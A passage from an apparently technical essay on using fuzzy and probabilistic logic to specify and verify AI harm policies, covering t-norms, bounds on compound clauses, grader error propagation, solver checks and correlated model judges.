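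The other explanation is that borderline contradictions are both true and false. Ripley defends this view elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with the highest ratings averaging 5.3 rather than 7. He suggests that Western students may have learned to avoid contradicting themselves. In a 2007 study by Huss and Yingli, Chinese participants were much more willing than Canadians to accept "It's raining and it's not raining" for a borderline drizzle. Ripley notes that the Chinese participants might instead have learned to favour contradictions, in which case the comparison would not support his view.

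### Equal parts, unequal compounds

People's acceptance of contradictions weakens Kamp's argument, which assumes that "harmful and not harmful" has degree 0. Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in Language*, gives this as one reason to reconsider fuzzy logic. But the paper's experiment still counts against fuzzy logic. Speakers judged "A and not A" truer than "B and not A", even though they judged A and B equally true.

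If a reply is as witty as it is harmful, any truth-functional "and" must give "harmful and not harmful" and "witty and not harmful" the same degree. Fine and Kamp expected the contradiction to get a lower degree, and Sauerland's speakers gave it a higher one. Either difference is incompatible with a single truth-functional "and". This is the hardest result for a fuzzy logician to accommodate, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about what degree a contradiction should have.

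Serchuk and colleagues found another difference that none of the three rules predicts. They gave 243 students several ways of stating that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, and asked which expressed the vagueness of the word most persuasively. (About half the students got "rich" instead.) Three of them were, in shortened form:

- If n grains are a heap, so are n − 1 grains.
- It is false that n grains are a heap and n − 1 grains are not.
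- Either n grains are not a heap, or n − 1 grains are.

With standard negation, De Morgan's laws give the "false" wording and the "either" wording the same degree under each of the three rules. Yet 67% of the students ranked the "false" wording above the "either" wording. They had to break ties, but if they had seen no difference, their choices should have split about evenly. The "if" wording ranked above both, which fits a logic that combines the minimum with the Łukasiewicz "if", but not one that uses the Łukasiewicz rule throughout, which gives all three wordings the same degree. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result, because persuasiveness is different from truth and the "either" wording is clumsy enough to put people off by itself.

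### Do the answers show what the words mean?

Nicholas Smith has defended fuzzy theories against both the old intuition and the new data. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022) describes his own theory as using the minimum for "and" and standard negation. On that theory, the wedding reply is "harmful and not harmful" to degree 0.4.

Smith points out that the critics mostly offer their own intuitions, and that other people's intuitions differ. Some critics mention this and press the objection anyway. Smith also argues that fuzzy logic has far more connectives than the critics consider, including a strong and a weak "and" in the same logic. That could explain why Alxatib and Pelletier's students split almost evenly over the contradiction, with some hearing the Łukasiewicz "and" and others the minimum. It can't explain the 30 students who accepted a conjunction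 and denied one of its parts, because under either "and" a conjunction is never truer than its less true part.

Smith's main reply is about linguistic competence, the knowledge needed to speak a language. If people were brought up always to write certain sentences in green and certain others in red, their behaviour would be perfectly regular but would reveal nothing about what the sentences mean. Smith thinks that answers about borderline compounds may be like this. Knowing how to use "tall" equips us to sort tall men from short ones, but perhaps it places no requirements on what we say when an experimenter asks whether a man of middling height is "tall and not tall".

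Ripley accepts the distinction between competence and the other things that influence an answer. But he argues that every theory of meaning must also explain how people get from what they know to the answer they give, and that we should prefer the theory that needs the less peculiar explanation. In reply to Smith, he added that people's discomfort with borderline cases is part of what the experiments are meant to study, and that asking people about such cases has worked well for simple judgements. Smith answered that his point was not about discomfort, since a person could be quite comfortable and still have no linguistic rule to follow.

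I think Smith is right that the data alone don't refute a theory of meaning. But if competence settles nothing about borderline compounds, it doesn't favour the minimum over the product either, and the fuzzy logician has to justify the choice of "and" some other way. Égré avoids the problem by modelling the answers themselves. In his 2017 probabilistic account, people perceive a height with some noise and compare it with a personal criterion, which they shift when asked whether somebody is "clearly" tall. He uses this to derive how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with its two parts.

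The philosopher Jamie Tappenden explains the intuition behind Fine's examples while keeping the connectives truth-functional. On his view, "the blob is not both red and orange" is neither true nor false if the blob is borderline for both colours, although it seems true to us. *Truth-Functional and Penumbral Intuitions* (Oms, 2010) sets out the reasoning. Suppose somebody who knows that Joe is taller than John says "John is tall and Joe is not", and you reply, "If Joe is taller than John, then if John is tall, Joe is." You are correcting a misuse of "tall", and for that purpose your sentence doesn't have to be true, as long as it could never be false, because then its negation could never be true. Tappenden says that you have "articulated" the sentence instead of asserting it. The two acts look the same from outside, so we mistake articulating for asserting and conclude that the sentence is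 true.

The philosopher Rosanna Keefe objects that a speaker could also use a false sentence to get a correction across, so the account would justify too much. Oms replies that articulation works because the sentence is not false, whereas a useful falsehood works by hinting at something else. Oms is less sure that speakers actually confuse the two acts.

A fuzzy logician could use the idea to explain why "not both harmful and not harmful" sounds fully true when the Gödel rule makes it half true. But if the idea were right, we would also expect people to feel strongly inclined to call the contradiction false, and many of the students in these experiments did not.

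Another of Tappenden's examples matters more to people who write policies. He invents a word, "tung", with only two rules. It applies to anything over 200 kilograms and does not apply to anything under 100. These rules let us count an object of 150 kilograms as tung and one of 160 as not tung. "Heavy" doesn't allow this, because anyone who understands the word knows that whatever is heavier than a heavy thing is heavy too. A policy that defines "harmful" only by clear examples at each end makes it a word like "tung". Unless the policy adds that a longer fast is never less harmful than a shorter one, a grader that follows it to the letter may rate a six-day fast as less harmful than a five-day one.

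### Asking raters about harm

Smith's distinction matters less for a specification of harm than it does in philosophy. An operator who wants the degree of "manipulative and harmful" to predict reviewers' judgments needs to know how reviewers answer, regardless of whether their answers come from competence or habit. The operator could have people or a language-model grader rate the compound directly, then compare the ratings with the degree the t-norm computes from the parts.

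Serchuk and colleagues offered 350 students six possible answers for "Susan is rich" and its "heavy" counterpart. About 30% said that the statement was neither true nor false, 22% that it was partially true and partially false, 20% that it was false, 12% that it was true or false but they didn't know which, 9% that it was both, and 8% that it was true. So only about a fifth chose "partially true and partially false", the answer that fits fuzzy logic. A rater with a single slider has to express all six opinions with it, and several of them probably end up near 0.5.

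A continuous scale avoids forcing a yes or no, though it doesn't remove this difficulty. In a 1977 study, the psychologist Gregg Oden had people judge truth by sticking a pin into a board 200 millimetres long, with one end marked "absolutely false" and the other "absolutely true". Raters could mark harm on a similar scale on a screen. The operator should collect ratings of the parts and of the compound from the same people, and look at individuals before averaging, because Ripley's averages hid what individual students thought.

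Using the share of raters who say "harmful" as the degree has a different problem. Cobreros and colleagues describe a view on which a middle value marks a case where people may answer either way, and they see no need to give each proportion of answers its own truth value. On that view, a reply that 30% of raters call harmful and one that 60% call harmful may both simply be borderline.

The wording of "not" may matter too. Alxatib and Pelletier report that Serchuk and colleagues found, in an earlier presentation, that students tended to call "Tim is not tall" something other than true or false in a borderline case, but called "it is not the case that Tim is tall" true. Their answers to longer compounds fitted no single kind of negation, so it is unclear how they understood either phrase. Standard negation gives both phrases the same degree, and a grader's instructions could easily contain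 both.

These experiments are a reason to test rating the compound as a single clause before relying on it, even though it looked like the simplest solution when the relation between two words changes with the conversation. The policy discussed earlier makes an exception for manipulative replies that are "merely persuasive", which no reply should satisfy. If raters treat that phrase as the students treated "tall and not tall", they will take it to mean "a bit of each" and accept it for exactly the borderline replies, which will then get through. An operator can check whether a language-model grader does the same by asking it, in separate conversations, to what degree a borderline reply is "manipulative", "not manipulative", and "manipulative and not manipulative".

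## What does a verified bound on the compound guarantee about its parts?

Suppose an operator has settled how to rate each clause and has proved that "not manipulative and not harmful" has a degree of at least 0.9 for every input in some set. A parent whose child uses the chatbot probably cares less about the compound than about one of its parts, and wants to know how harmful a reply can be. The proof answers that question whichever t-norm the operator chose. (All degrees in this section are illustrations.)

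The Gödel rule is the most lenient t-norm, so no t-norm can give a compound a higher degree than its worst clause has. If the compound reaches 0.9, then

0.9 ≤ T(a, b) ≤ a and 0.9 ≤ T(a, b) ≤ b.

T-norms are commutative and associative, so with more than two clauses we can pick any clause, with degree a, and group the others into a single degree r. Then 0.9 ≤ T(a, r) ≤ a, as before. So a lower bound of 0.9 on a conjunction puts every clause at 0.9 or above, however many there are. With standard negation, no reply in the set is harmful to a degree above 0.1.

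The argument works at every threshold, but not all such results do. For example, DL2, a logic that turns specifications into training objectives, guarantees that the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the specification. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) consider this guarantee of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice.

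The argument requires a t-norm. An average can be high even when one clause is at 0, and under a uninorm a high-scoring clause may raise the compound's degree above that of a lower-scoring one. The name of a rule is not enough to go by either. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* contains experiments labelled "Łukasiewicz" that used a less strict "and", because the original rule provided too little signal for training. That is reasonable for training, but a lower bound of 0.9 under a looser function does not guarantee that every clause is at least 0.9.

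The same problem can arise with the word "every". Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, check whether image-recognition networks respect rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". One of their options is to compute "every pixel obeys the rule" as the mean over the pixels instead of the infimum. If an operator averaged over replies in the same way, a bound of 0.9 on the mean would allow one reply in ten to have degree 0.

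### What the product and Łukasiewicz bounds add

Under the Gödel rule, the converse also holds, so the compound reaches 0.9 whenever every clause does. A bound of 0.9 on the compound is therefore equivalent to a separate bound of 0.9 on each clause. A reply can satisfy it while being manipulative, deceptive, harmful and insulting at once, each to degree 0.1.

A product bound also limits how far the clauses can fall below 1 together. For example, if the product of a five-clause policy is at least 0.9 and one clause is at 0.9, the other four must be at 1. If one clause is at 0.95, the other four must multiply to at least 0.947.

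A lower bound of 0.9 on a Łukasiewicz conjunction means that the clauses' shortfalls from 1 add up to at most 0.1. If a reply falls 0.06 short on the harm clause, the policy's other clauses can together fall short by at most 0.04.

At a threshold as high as 0.9, the product rule limits the total shortfall almost as tightly as the Łukasiewicz rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the values of −ln a for all the clauses add up to at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Each shortfall 1 − a is at most −ln a, so the total shortfall has the same limit, however many clauses there are. Under either rule, a reply can have at most two clauses at 0.95 or below, and at most five at 0.98 or below. The limits differ more at lower thresholds. At 0.5, the shortfalls of ten clauses can add up to 0.5 under the Łukasiewicz rule and 0.67 under the product rule.

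### Converting one bound into another

If a specification uses only "and", a bound verified under a stricter rule also holds under a more lenient one. The bound weakens in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the number of clauses n. If θ is the Gödel bound, every clause may have degree θ, so the product may be as low as θⁿ and the Łukasiewicz degree as low as 1 − n(1 − θ), or 0 if that is negative. If θ is the product bound, the Łukasiewicz degree is lowest when all the clauses have equal degrees, which gives n × θ^(1/n) − (n − 1). The table applies these formulas to a bound of 0.9.

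| Clauses | Gödel bound of 0.9: product at least | Gödel bound of 0.9: Łukasiewicz at least | Product bound of 0.9: Łukasiewicz at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.896 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.895 |

If one company publishes a Gödel bound of 0.9 for a ten-clause policy and another publishes a Łukasiewicz bound of 0.5 for the same policy and grader, neither bound implies the other. The first company's replies may have a Łukasiewicz degree of 0, and the second company's may score only 0.5 on one clause.

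An operator can avoid some of the loss by publishing a bound for each clause. If "not manipulative" never falls below 0.99 and "not harmful" never falls below 0.9, the compound is at least 0.9 under the Gödel rule, 0.891 under the product rule and 0.89 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

Separate bounds on the clauses can still understate the compound's lowest degree, because the clauses may have different worst inputs. Suppose a chatbot's diet advice is always "not manipulative" to degree 1 but sometimes "not harmful" only to degree 0.9, while its shopping advice is always "not harmful" to degree 1 but sometimes "not manipulative" only to degree 0.9. Each clause then has a bound of 0.9, and together these bounds guarantee only 0.81 under the product rule and 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz rule. But every reply satisfies the compound to at least degree 0.9 under either rule. To prove that, the operator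 has to verify the clauses together. The Gödel rule never requires this, because the compound's lowest degree over all inputs equals the smallest of the clauses' lowest degrees.

### When the specification forbids a combination

A policy may allow some harmful replies, such as a frank answer about a risky sport, and some manipulative ones, such as a sales pitch, but forbid replies that are both. The operator then needs an upper bound, such as requiring that the degree of "harmful and manipulative" never exceed 0.1. A reply that has both faults to degree 0.5 fails this test under the Gödel rule (0.5) and the product rule (0.25) but passes under the Łukasiewicz rule (0). The order of strictness is the reverse of that for a lower bound, because a rule that gives "and" a lower degree makes an upper bound easier to meet.

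The guarantee about the parts is also much weaker. A reply can be harmful to degree 1 and still pass if it isn't manipulative at all, so the bound doesn't limit any single fault. It only limits how high all the faults can be at once. The table shows the highest degree they can all have while their conjunction stays at 0.1.

| Faults | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
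| 5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Under the Łukasiewicz rule, a ban on ten faults occurring together therefore permits a reply that has each of the ten to degree 0.91. In English, "never both harmful and manipulative" sounds a lot like "neither harmful nor manipulative". Someone who wants the second and picks the Łukasiewicz rule because it seems cautious will get the most permissive reading of the first.

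Runtime alarms have the same structure. Schwalbe and colleagues define a monitor as the negation of a rule and raise an alarm when its degree reaches a threshold. Suppose a car's camera system detects a limb to degree 0.6 and a person in the same place to degree 0.4. If "if A, then B" is computed as "not A, or B", the negation of "if there is a limb, there is a person" is "there is a limb and no person". Its degree is min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 under the Gödel rule, 0.36 under the product rule and 0.2 under the Łukasiewicz rule. With a threshold of 0.5, only the Gödel version raises an alarm.

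For longer formulas, the general rule is to count the negations above each connective or clause, treating the condition of an "if" as one more negation. With standard negation, this settles how a bound passes down to the parts:

- Under an even number of negations, a lower bound on an "and" passes intact to each of its parts, while a lower bound on an "or" says only that the parts are not all low.
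- Under an odd number, the lower bound has become an upper bound. It passes intact to each part of an "or", because every t-conorm lies at or above the maximum, while for an "and" it says only that the parts are not all high.

If the requirement "not manipulative, and not both harmful and unsolicited" has a verified lower bound of 0.9, then "not manipulative" is at least 0.9 and "harmful and unsolicited" is at most 0.1, because the outer "and" is not negated. The inner "and" is negated once, so the only guarantee about harm and unsolicited advice is the one in the table of faults.

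Counting negations also gives a way to obtain a lower bound that holds under all three rules. Under an even number of negations, the Łukasiewicz "and" and the Gödel "or" give the lowest overall result. Under an odd number, the Gödel "and" and the Łukasiewicz "or" do. Suppose a reply is "not manipulative" to degree 0.9, harmful to degree 0.5 and unsolicited to degree 0.5. The requirement then gets 0.5 under the Gödel rule, 0.675 under the product rule and 0.9 under the Łukasiewicz rule. Choosing the lowest-scoring connective at each position computes the inner "and" as min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, negates it to 0.5, and joins it to the other clause by 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. If the operator proves a lower bound for this mixture, the bound also holds under each of the three rules.

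With residual negation under the Gödel and product rules, any lower bound above 0 on "not harmful", even 0.01, means that the reply is harmful to degree exactly 0. Any such bound on "not (harmful and manipulative)" means that at least one of the two faults has degree exactly 0. If the grader never returns exactly 0, no one can prove either guarantee.

### How grader errors spread

Suppose an operator compares the grader's degrees with a review panel's average ratings and finds that the degree for each clause is off by up to 0.05. The reader wants to know what rating the panel would have given the compound.

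The Gödel rule takes the minimum, and *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) states that the minimum of k numbers changes by no more than the largest change in any one of them. *Bridging Static and Dynamic Program Analysis using Fuzzy Logic* (2017) proves a weaker property for all three rules. If one input changes and the other stays fixed, the result changes by no more than that input does. When several clauses are wrong at once, the error in the result is therefore at most the sum of their errors.

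A five-clause conjunction can thus be off by up to 0.05 under the Gödel rule and up to 0.25 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The 0.25 bound also holds for the product rule, but the largest possible error there is 1 − 0.95⁵, about 0.226.

Even if the operator proves that a five-clause policy has degree 1 on the grader's numbers, the panel's degree could be as low as 0.75 under the Łukasiewicz rule and 0.77 under the product rule, so no proof on these numbers could support a claim of 0.9 under either rule. Under the Gödel rule, the operator need only prove 0.95 to claim 0.9. To claim 0.9 under the Łukasiewicz rule, the grader's error would have to be at most 0.02 on each clause, and with an error of 0.02 the computed degree would have to be 1.

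The guarantee for a single clause is much stronger. If the computed compound is at least 0.9, each computed clause is at least 0.9, so the panel would put each clause at 0.85 or above. This is true for all three rules, however many clauses the policy has.

Repeating a clause makes errors larger, because under the Łukasiewicz and product rules a clause that appears twice contributes its error twice. "If" can also make errors larger when the specifier uses a residuum. Schwalbe and colleagues mention that the Gödel and product versions are unstable when both parts have low degrees. Suppose the rule is "if the user is vulnerable, the reply is not manipulative", and the user is vulnerable to degree 0.1. If the grader rates the reply "not manipulative" to degree 0.05 and the panel rates it 0.1, the rule's degree moves from 0.5 to 1 under the product version and from 0.05 to 1 under the Gödel version.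 Under the Łukasiewicz version it moves from 0.95 to 1, a change no larger than the grader's error.

When a developer trains a chatbot to score well with the grader, the errors tend to point the same way, because the training favors replies that the grader overrates. Random errors, by contrast, partly cancel in a sum, and therefore under the Łukasiewicz rule. They don't cancel under the Gödel rule, where the compound takes the rating of the lowest-rated clause, so random errors pull the degrees of long policies down.

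The margin of 0.05 is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it comes only from the replies that the panel read, whereas the proof covers every input in the set. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend calibrating a network's outputs before treating them as truth values, that is, adjusting them so that the confidence they express matches how often they are right. Calibration corrects ratings on average but doesn't cap the error on each reply.

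### What a solver has to check

The t-norm determines what counts as a counterexample to a lower bound. For "not manipulative and not harmful" with a threshold of 0.9, where a and b are the clauses' degrees, the search looks for

- a < 0.9 or b < 0.9 under the Gödel rule;
- a + b < 1.9 under the Łukasiewicz rule;
- a × b < 0.9 under the product rule.

The Gödel search splits into one query per clause, and the operator can run these queries on separate machines or assign them to separate teams. It still splits if the clauses contain "or", because the requirement then fails only if every alternative in some clause is below 0.9, and checking this also takes only simple inequalities. The Łukasiewicz search needs one linear inequality, that the degrees of the n clauses sum to less than n − 0.1. The product search needs a nonlinear inequality.

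*Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (Castro, 2026) describes how to turn any formula of the three logics into input for a numerical solver. The method uses a variable for the degree of each part of the formula and adds constraints that tie it to the degrees of the smaller parts it contains. For the Łukasiewicz "if", an additional 0-or-1 variable records which of the two parts has the higher degree. Each requirement has a lower and an upper limit, so prohibitions fit the same format. The product rule needs a constraint that multiplies two variables, so product logic doesn't fit into mixed-integer linear programming, the standard method for problems with linear constraints and some whole-number variables.

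Castro also notes a shortcut for Łukasiewicz requirements that consist of groups of alternatives joined by "and". Ordinary linear programming can solve them if they have only lower limits. This determines whether some set of degrees meets the requirement, but a verifier has to check whether some reply falls short of it. That check replaces the lower limit with an upper one, so the shortcut doesn't carry over.

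Taking logarithms avoids the multiplication. Vidal (2016), in *MNiBLoS*, maps each degree to its logarithm, a number from minus infinity to 0, so that the solver needs only linear arithmetic. Standard negation breaks this linearity, since the logarithm of 1 − a is not a linear function of the logarithm of a. A specifier could avoid the problem by having the grader rate "not harmful" directly.

Castro argues that Vidal's solver can report a solution where none exists, and gives an example in which the formula can only have degree 1 or a degree of at most 0.5, but the required degree is 0.75. For a harm specification, this mistake would produce a false counterexample, which wastes time but doesn't certify anything unsafe. In Castro's tests on random product-logic problems with 40 variables, the best version of his solver took a median of 0.014 seconds, while Vidal's typically reached the 300-second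 limit. So the nonlinear rule need not be slow, though these problems contained no neural network, which is usually the larger part of the work.

At high thresholds, a specifier who wants the product rule can verify the Łukasiewicz inequality instead. If the shortfalls add up to at most 0.1, the product is at least 0.9. This check can fail to prove a true product bound of 0.9 only if some reply's shortfalls add up to between 0.1 and about 0.105. The range is much wider at a threshold of 0.5. With two clauses, the check can reject a system that meets the product bound if some reply's shortfalls add up to between 0.5 and about 0.59.

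Rounding is a more serious problem than speed. Castro warns that solvers with finite-precision arithmetic may miss some solutions. In verification, those solutions are counterexamples, so a solver that misses them reports a bound that doesn't hold. The operator can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stronger bound than the published one, say 0.901 for a claim of 0.9.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) adds that even verifiers designed to be complete contain bugs, which an attacker could exploit. The remedy is for the verifier to output evidence that a much simpler program can check. For Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, researchers built a checker based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear equations has a solution. A later team wrote a version with exact arithmetic in a theorem prover and proved that version correct. This kind of evidence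 suits the Gödel and Łukasiewicz searches because their conditions on the clauses' degrees are linear.

### What a published bound should state

If a company announces that it has "verified its harm policy to 0.9 in product logic", a reader can't tell which of these guarantees applies.

The statement of a guarantee needs to give the formula for each connective, because the same symbol can stand for different operations. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses ∧ for the minimum in the product logic entry of its table of logics, and a different symbol for multiplication. Castro uses ∧ for multiplication. For a five-clause policy, a bound of 0.9 on the minimum allows a product as low as 0.59. The statement also needs the formula for "every", since a bound on the mean over replies guarantees nothing for any particular user.

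The negation also needs an explicit formula, because systems that share the name "product logic" can define it differently. Schwalbe and colleagues use 1 minus the degree in all three logics, whereas Castro uses residual negation for Gödel and product logic.

A statement of a verified bound should give the threshold, whether it is a floor or a ceiling, and the number of clauses. It should also include the exact wording of the specification, because logically equivalent wordings can have different degrees. For the error margin, it should specify how far the grader may be off on each clause, compared with whom, and on which replies.

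An operator can give a complete statement in three sentences: "For every input in the set S, 'not manipulative and not harmful' has a degree of at least 0.9, where 'and' is max(0, a + b − 1) and 'not' is 1 minus the degree. On 2,000 sampled replies, the grader's degree for each clause was within 0.02 of the average from five reviewers. Wherever that margin holds, the reviewers' average is at least 0.88 for each clause, which gives at least 0.86 for the whole."

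## What changes if the degrees are probabilities?

Many graders are classifiers, and the number they return estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. An operator can put that number into a t-norm like any other degree, but probability theory already has rules for "and", and they leave the specifier less choice. Suppose 0.7 and 0.6 are the probabilities that the wedding reply is not manipulative and that it is not harmful. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrations.)

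Picture 100 equally likely ways the truth about the reply could turn out. It is manipulative in 30 of them and harmful in 40. The number of cases in which it is neither depends on how the two groups overlap:

- If the reply is harmful whenever it is manipulative, the 30 lie inside the 40, and 60 clean cases remain.
- If the two faults never occur together, they take up 70 cases, and 30 remain.
- If the faults are independent, so that one tells us nothing about the other, then 12 of the 30 manipulative cases are also harmful. The faults take up 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 cases, and 42 remain.

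These are the results of the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product rules, in that order.

The same reasoning works for any two clauses that hold with probabilities a and b. Both can't hold more often than either one does, so the probability of "A and B" is at most min(a, b). The clauses fail with probabilities 1 − a and 1 − b, so at least one of them fails with probability at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). That leaves at least a + b − 1 for the cases in which both hold:

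max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

These are the Fréchet bounds. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The Łukasiewicz rule applies this bound to the clauses' failures by adding them up.

If the degrees are probabilities, choosing a t-norm means assuming how the events depend on each other, and some t-norms require a dependence that is impossible. The drastic product, for example, gives the wedding reply 0, although at least 30 clean cases remain however the faults overlap. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020) prove in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* that the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds are sharp for any number of events, as long as every combination of the events is possible. They also study the Frank t-norms, a family that includes the three standard rules and a continuum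 of rules between them. Each rule in the family gives a possible probability for a conjunction of two events.

With three events, the Łukasiewicz rule can give probabilities that are impossible together. Suppose a reply has probability 0.5 of being manipulative, 0.5 of being harmful and 0.5 of being deceptive. The rule gives every pair of faults probability 0, so no two occur together. But then the probability of at least one fault would be 1.5. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that the minimum and the product never cause this problem for three events. The Łukasiewicz rule gives a correct lower bound for any one conjunction, but it can't always give the exact probabilities of all the conjunctions at once.

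### Ten clauses at 0.95

If a policy has ten clauses that each hold with probability 0.95, each clause fails on an average of 50 in every 1,000 replies. If all ten fail on the same 50 replies, 950 replies satisfy the whole policy. If no two clauses fail on the same reply, 500 do. If the failures are independent, about 599 do.

If each of ten clauses holds with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten hold is between 0.5 and 0.95, and about 0.60 if they are independent. An operator who reports the minimum, 0.95, is claiming the best case. An operator who knows nothing about how the clauses depend on each other can still promise at least 0.5. For twenty such clauses the lower bound is 0. That 0 made a nearly perfect reply look like a complete failure when it was read as a degree, but as a bound it only means that the clause probabilities alone can't guarantee a positive probability that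 all twenty hold.

The true probability can be far from the one calculated by assuming independence. Suppose no clause fails in nine conversations out of ten, and in the tenth, because the user is in a crisis, each of the ten clauses fails independently with probability 0.5. Each clause then holds with probability 0.95 overall, but all ten hold with probability 0.90.

For a forbidden combination, the cautious rule is the minimum. If a reply is harmful with probability 0.05 and manipulative with probability 0.05, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.0025 for both together, but the true probability could be as high as 0.05, twenty times higher.

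A bound on every reply also means something different if the degrees are probabilities. Fuzzy logic takes the infimum, so if each reply is "not harmful" to degree 0.999, then "no reply is harmful" also has degree 0.999, whether there are ten replies or a million. If 0.999 is a probability, the chance that 1,000 replies are all harmless is about 0.37 if the replies are independent, and could be as low as 0 if they aren't. The expected number of harmful replies is easier to work out because it doesn't depend on how the failures are related. It is 1 for 1,000 replies and 1,000 for a million.

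### One distribution in place of a rule for "and"

The specifier can write down a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false clauses, instead of a rule for "and". Here are three joint distributions for the wedding reply. In all three, the reply is manipulative with probability 0.3 and harmful with probability 0.4.

| The reply is | Harmful whenever manipulative | Independent faults | Faults never together |
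|---|---|---|---|
| manipulative and harmful | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 |
| manipulative only | 0 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| harmful only | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

The probability of any compound is the sum of the rows in which it is true. "Harmful and not harmful" is true in no row, so its probability is 0 in every column. "Harmful and harmful" is true in the same rows as "harmful", so it has the same probability. For a reply that is harmful with probability 0.5, the two compounds have probabilities 0 and 0.5, although every part has probability 0.5. Hans Kamp showed that no function of the parts' degrees can give both values. A joint distribution can, because it also specifies the cases in which both clauses are true.

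Equivalent wordings also get equal probabilities, since they are true in the same rows of the truth table. Splitting "not harmful" into medical and non-medical cases leaves the painkiller reply at 0.9, no matter how uncertain the grader is about "medical".

With probabilities, we still have to choose how to read "if" in a rule such as "if the user is vulnerable, the reply is not manipulative". Suppose the user is vulnerable with probability 0.8 and the reply is not manipulative with probability 0.7. Read as "the user is not vulnerable, or the reply is not manipulative", the rule has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Read as a conditional probability, which counts only the cases where the user is vulnerable, it has a value between 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Gilio and Sanfilippo treat a conditional as a bet that is called off if the condition fails, which fits the second reading.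 The difference matters most when the condition is rare. If only one user in ten is vulnerable, the first reading gives at least 0.9 even for a chatbot that manipulates every vulnerable user.

### Degrees as a measure over sharp definitions

Philosophers have a counterpart to this for vague words, in which a statement's degree is the share of precisifications (ways of making the words precise) that make it true. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, associates this reading with David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. The reading gives 0 to "Harry is bald and not bald", and also to "Harry is bald and Jimmy is not" if Jimmy is the balder of the two. The ten equally weighted content policies with different fasting limits were a small example.

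The specifier can simply count the precisifications if there are ten of them. But if the permissible limits on fasting form a continuous range from one day to ten, the specifier needs a measure, which assigns weight to parts of the range. If intervals of equal length get equal weight, a five-day fast exceeds 44% of the limits. If equal ratios get equal weight, so that the interval from one day to two counts as much as the interval from five to ten, it exceeds 70%. Williams says he is agnostic about whether there is a privileged way of counting in such cases. He suggests weighting definitions by how well they fit the facts that fix a word's meaning, but expects any such construction to be controversial.

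In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Joseph Halpern also considers defining the degree of a statement as the fraction of agents for whom it is true. Here too he finds "no functional connection" between the degree of a conjunction and those of its parts. If 40% of reviewers call a reply harmful and 40% call it manipulative, the share who call it both could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. He expects most statements to have degrees near 0 or 1, because people could not communicate if they disagreed about most uses of a word.

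Williams also explores a link between degrees and belief, on which someone who knows that a statement is true on half the precisifications should be 50% confident in it. This lets a grader combine the two kinds of doubt. Suppose the man has a 0.1 probability of being diabetic, and the fast is harmful under every policy if he is and under four policies out of ten if he isn't. The grader should then report 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

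### What the distribution costs

A joint distribution over n clauses has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, which is 1,023 for ten clauses and over a million for twenty, so in practice people restrict the form of the distribution instead of estimating each number. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports that most practical systems combining neural networks with logical rules assume that the network's outputs are independent given the input, because this greatly simplifies a computation that is intractable in general. The alternatives it names are mixtures of independent distributions, like the one in the example of the user in a crisis, and Bayesian networks, which specify only the direct dependencies between variables.

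*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls independence a modelling choice that the field doesn't require. A rule-based system that starts from independent basic facts can still reach dependent conclusions if several rules use the same fact. Computing the probabilities is still hard. Systems often compile the rules into a circuit that answers many queries in time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the formula. Approximations are faster but may reduce accuracy or weaken the guarantee.

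An operator who doesn't want to model the dependence between clauses can bound it. Suppose that in the ten-clause policy, "not harmful" fails together with each of the other nine clauses on at least 2% of replies. "Not harmful" fails on 5% of replies, and each other clause then adds failures on at most another 3%, so at most 5 + 9 × 3 = 32% of replies fail at least one clause. The lower bound rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The 2% has to come from labelled replies, and it may not hold on inputs unlike them.

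Independence is a risky assumption when language models do the grading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine model judges and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies put one question to several judges, whereas a specification puts several questions to one grader. One model's errors on ten clauses are probably at least as correlated as the errors of ten different models, but neither study measured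 this.

### PL-Guard: rules over a language model's probabilities

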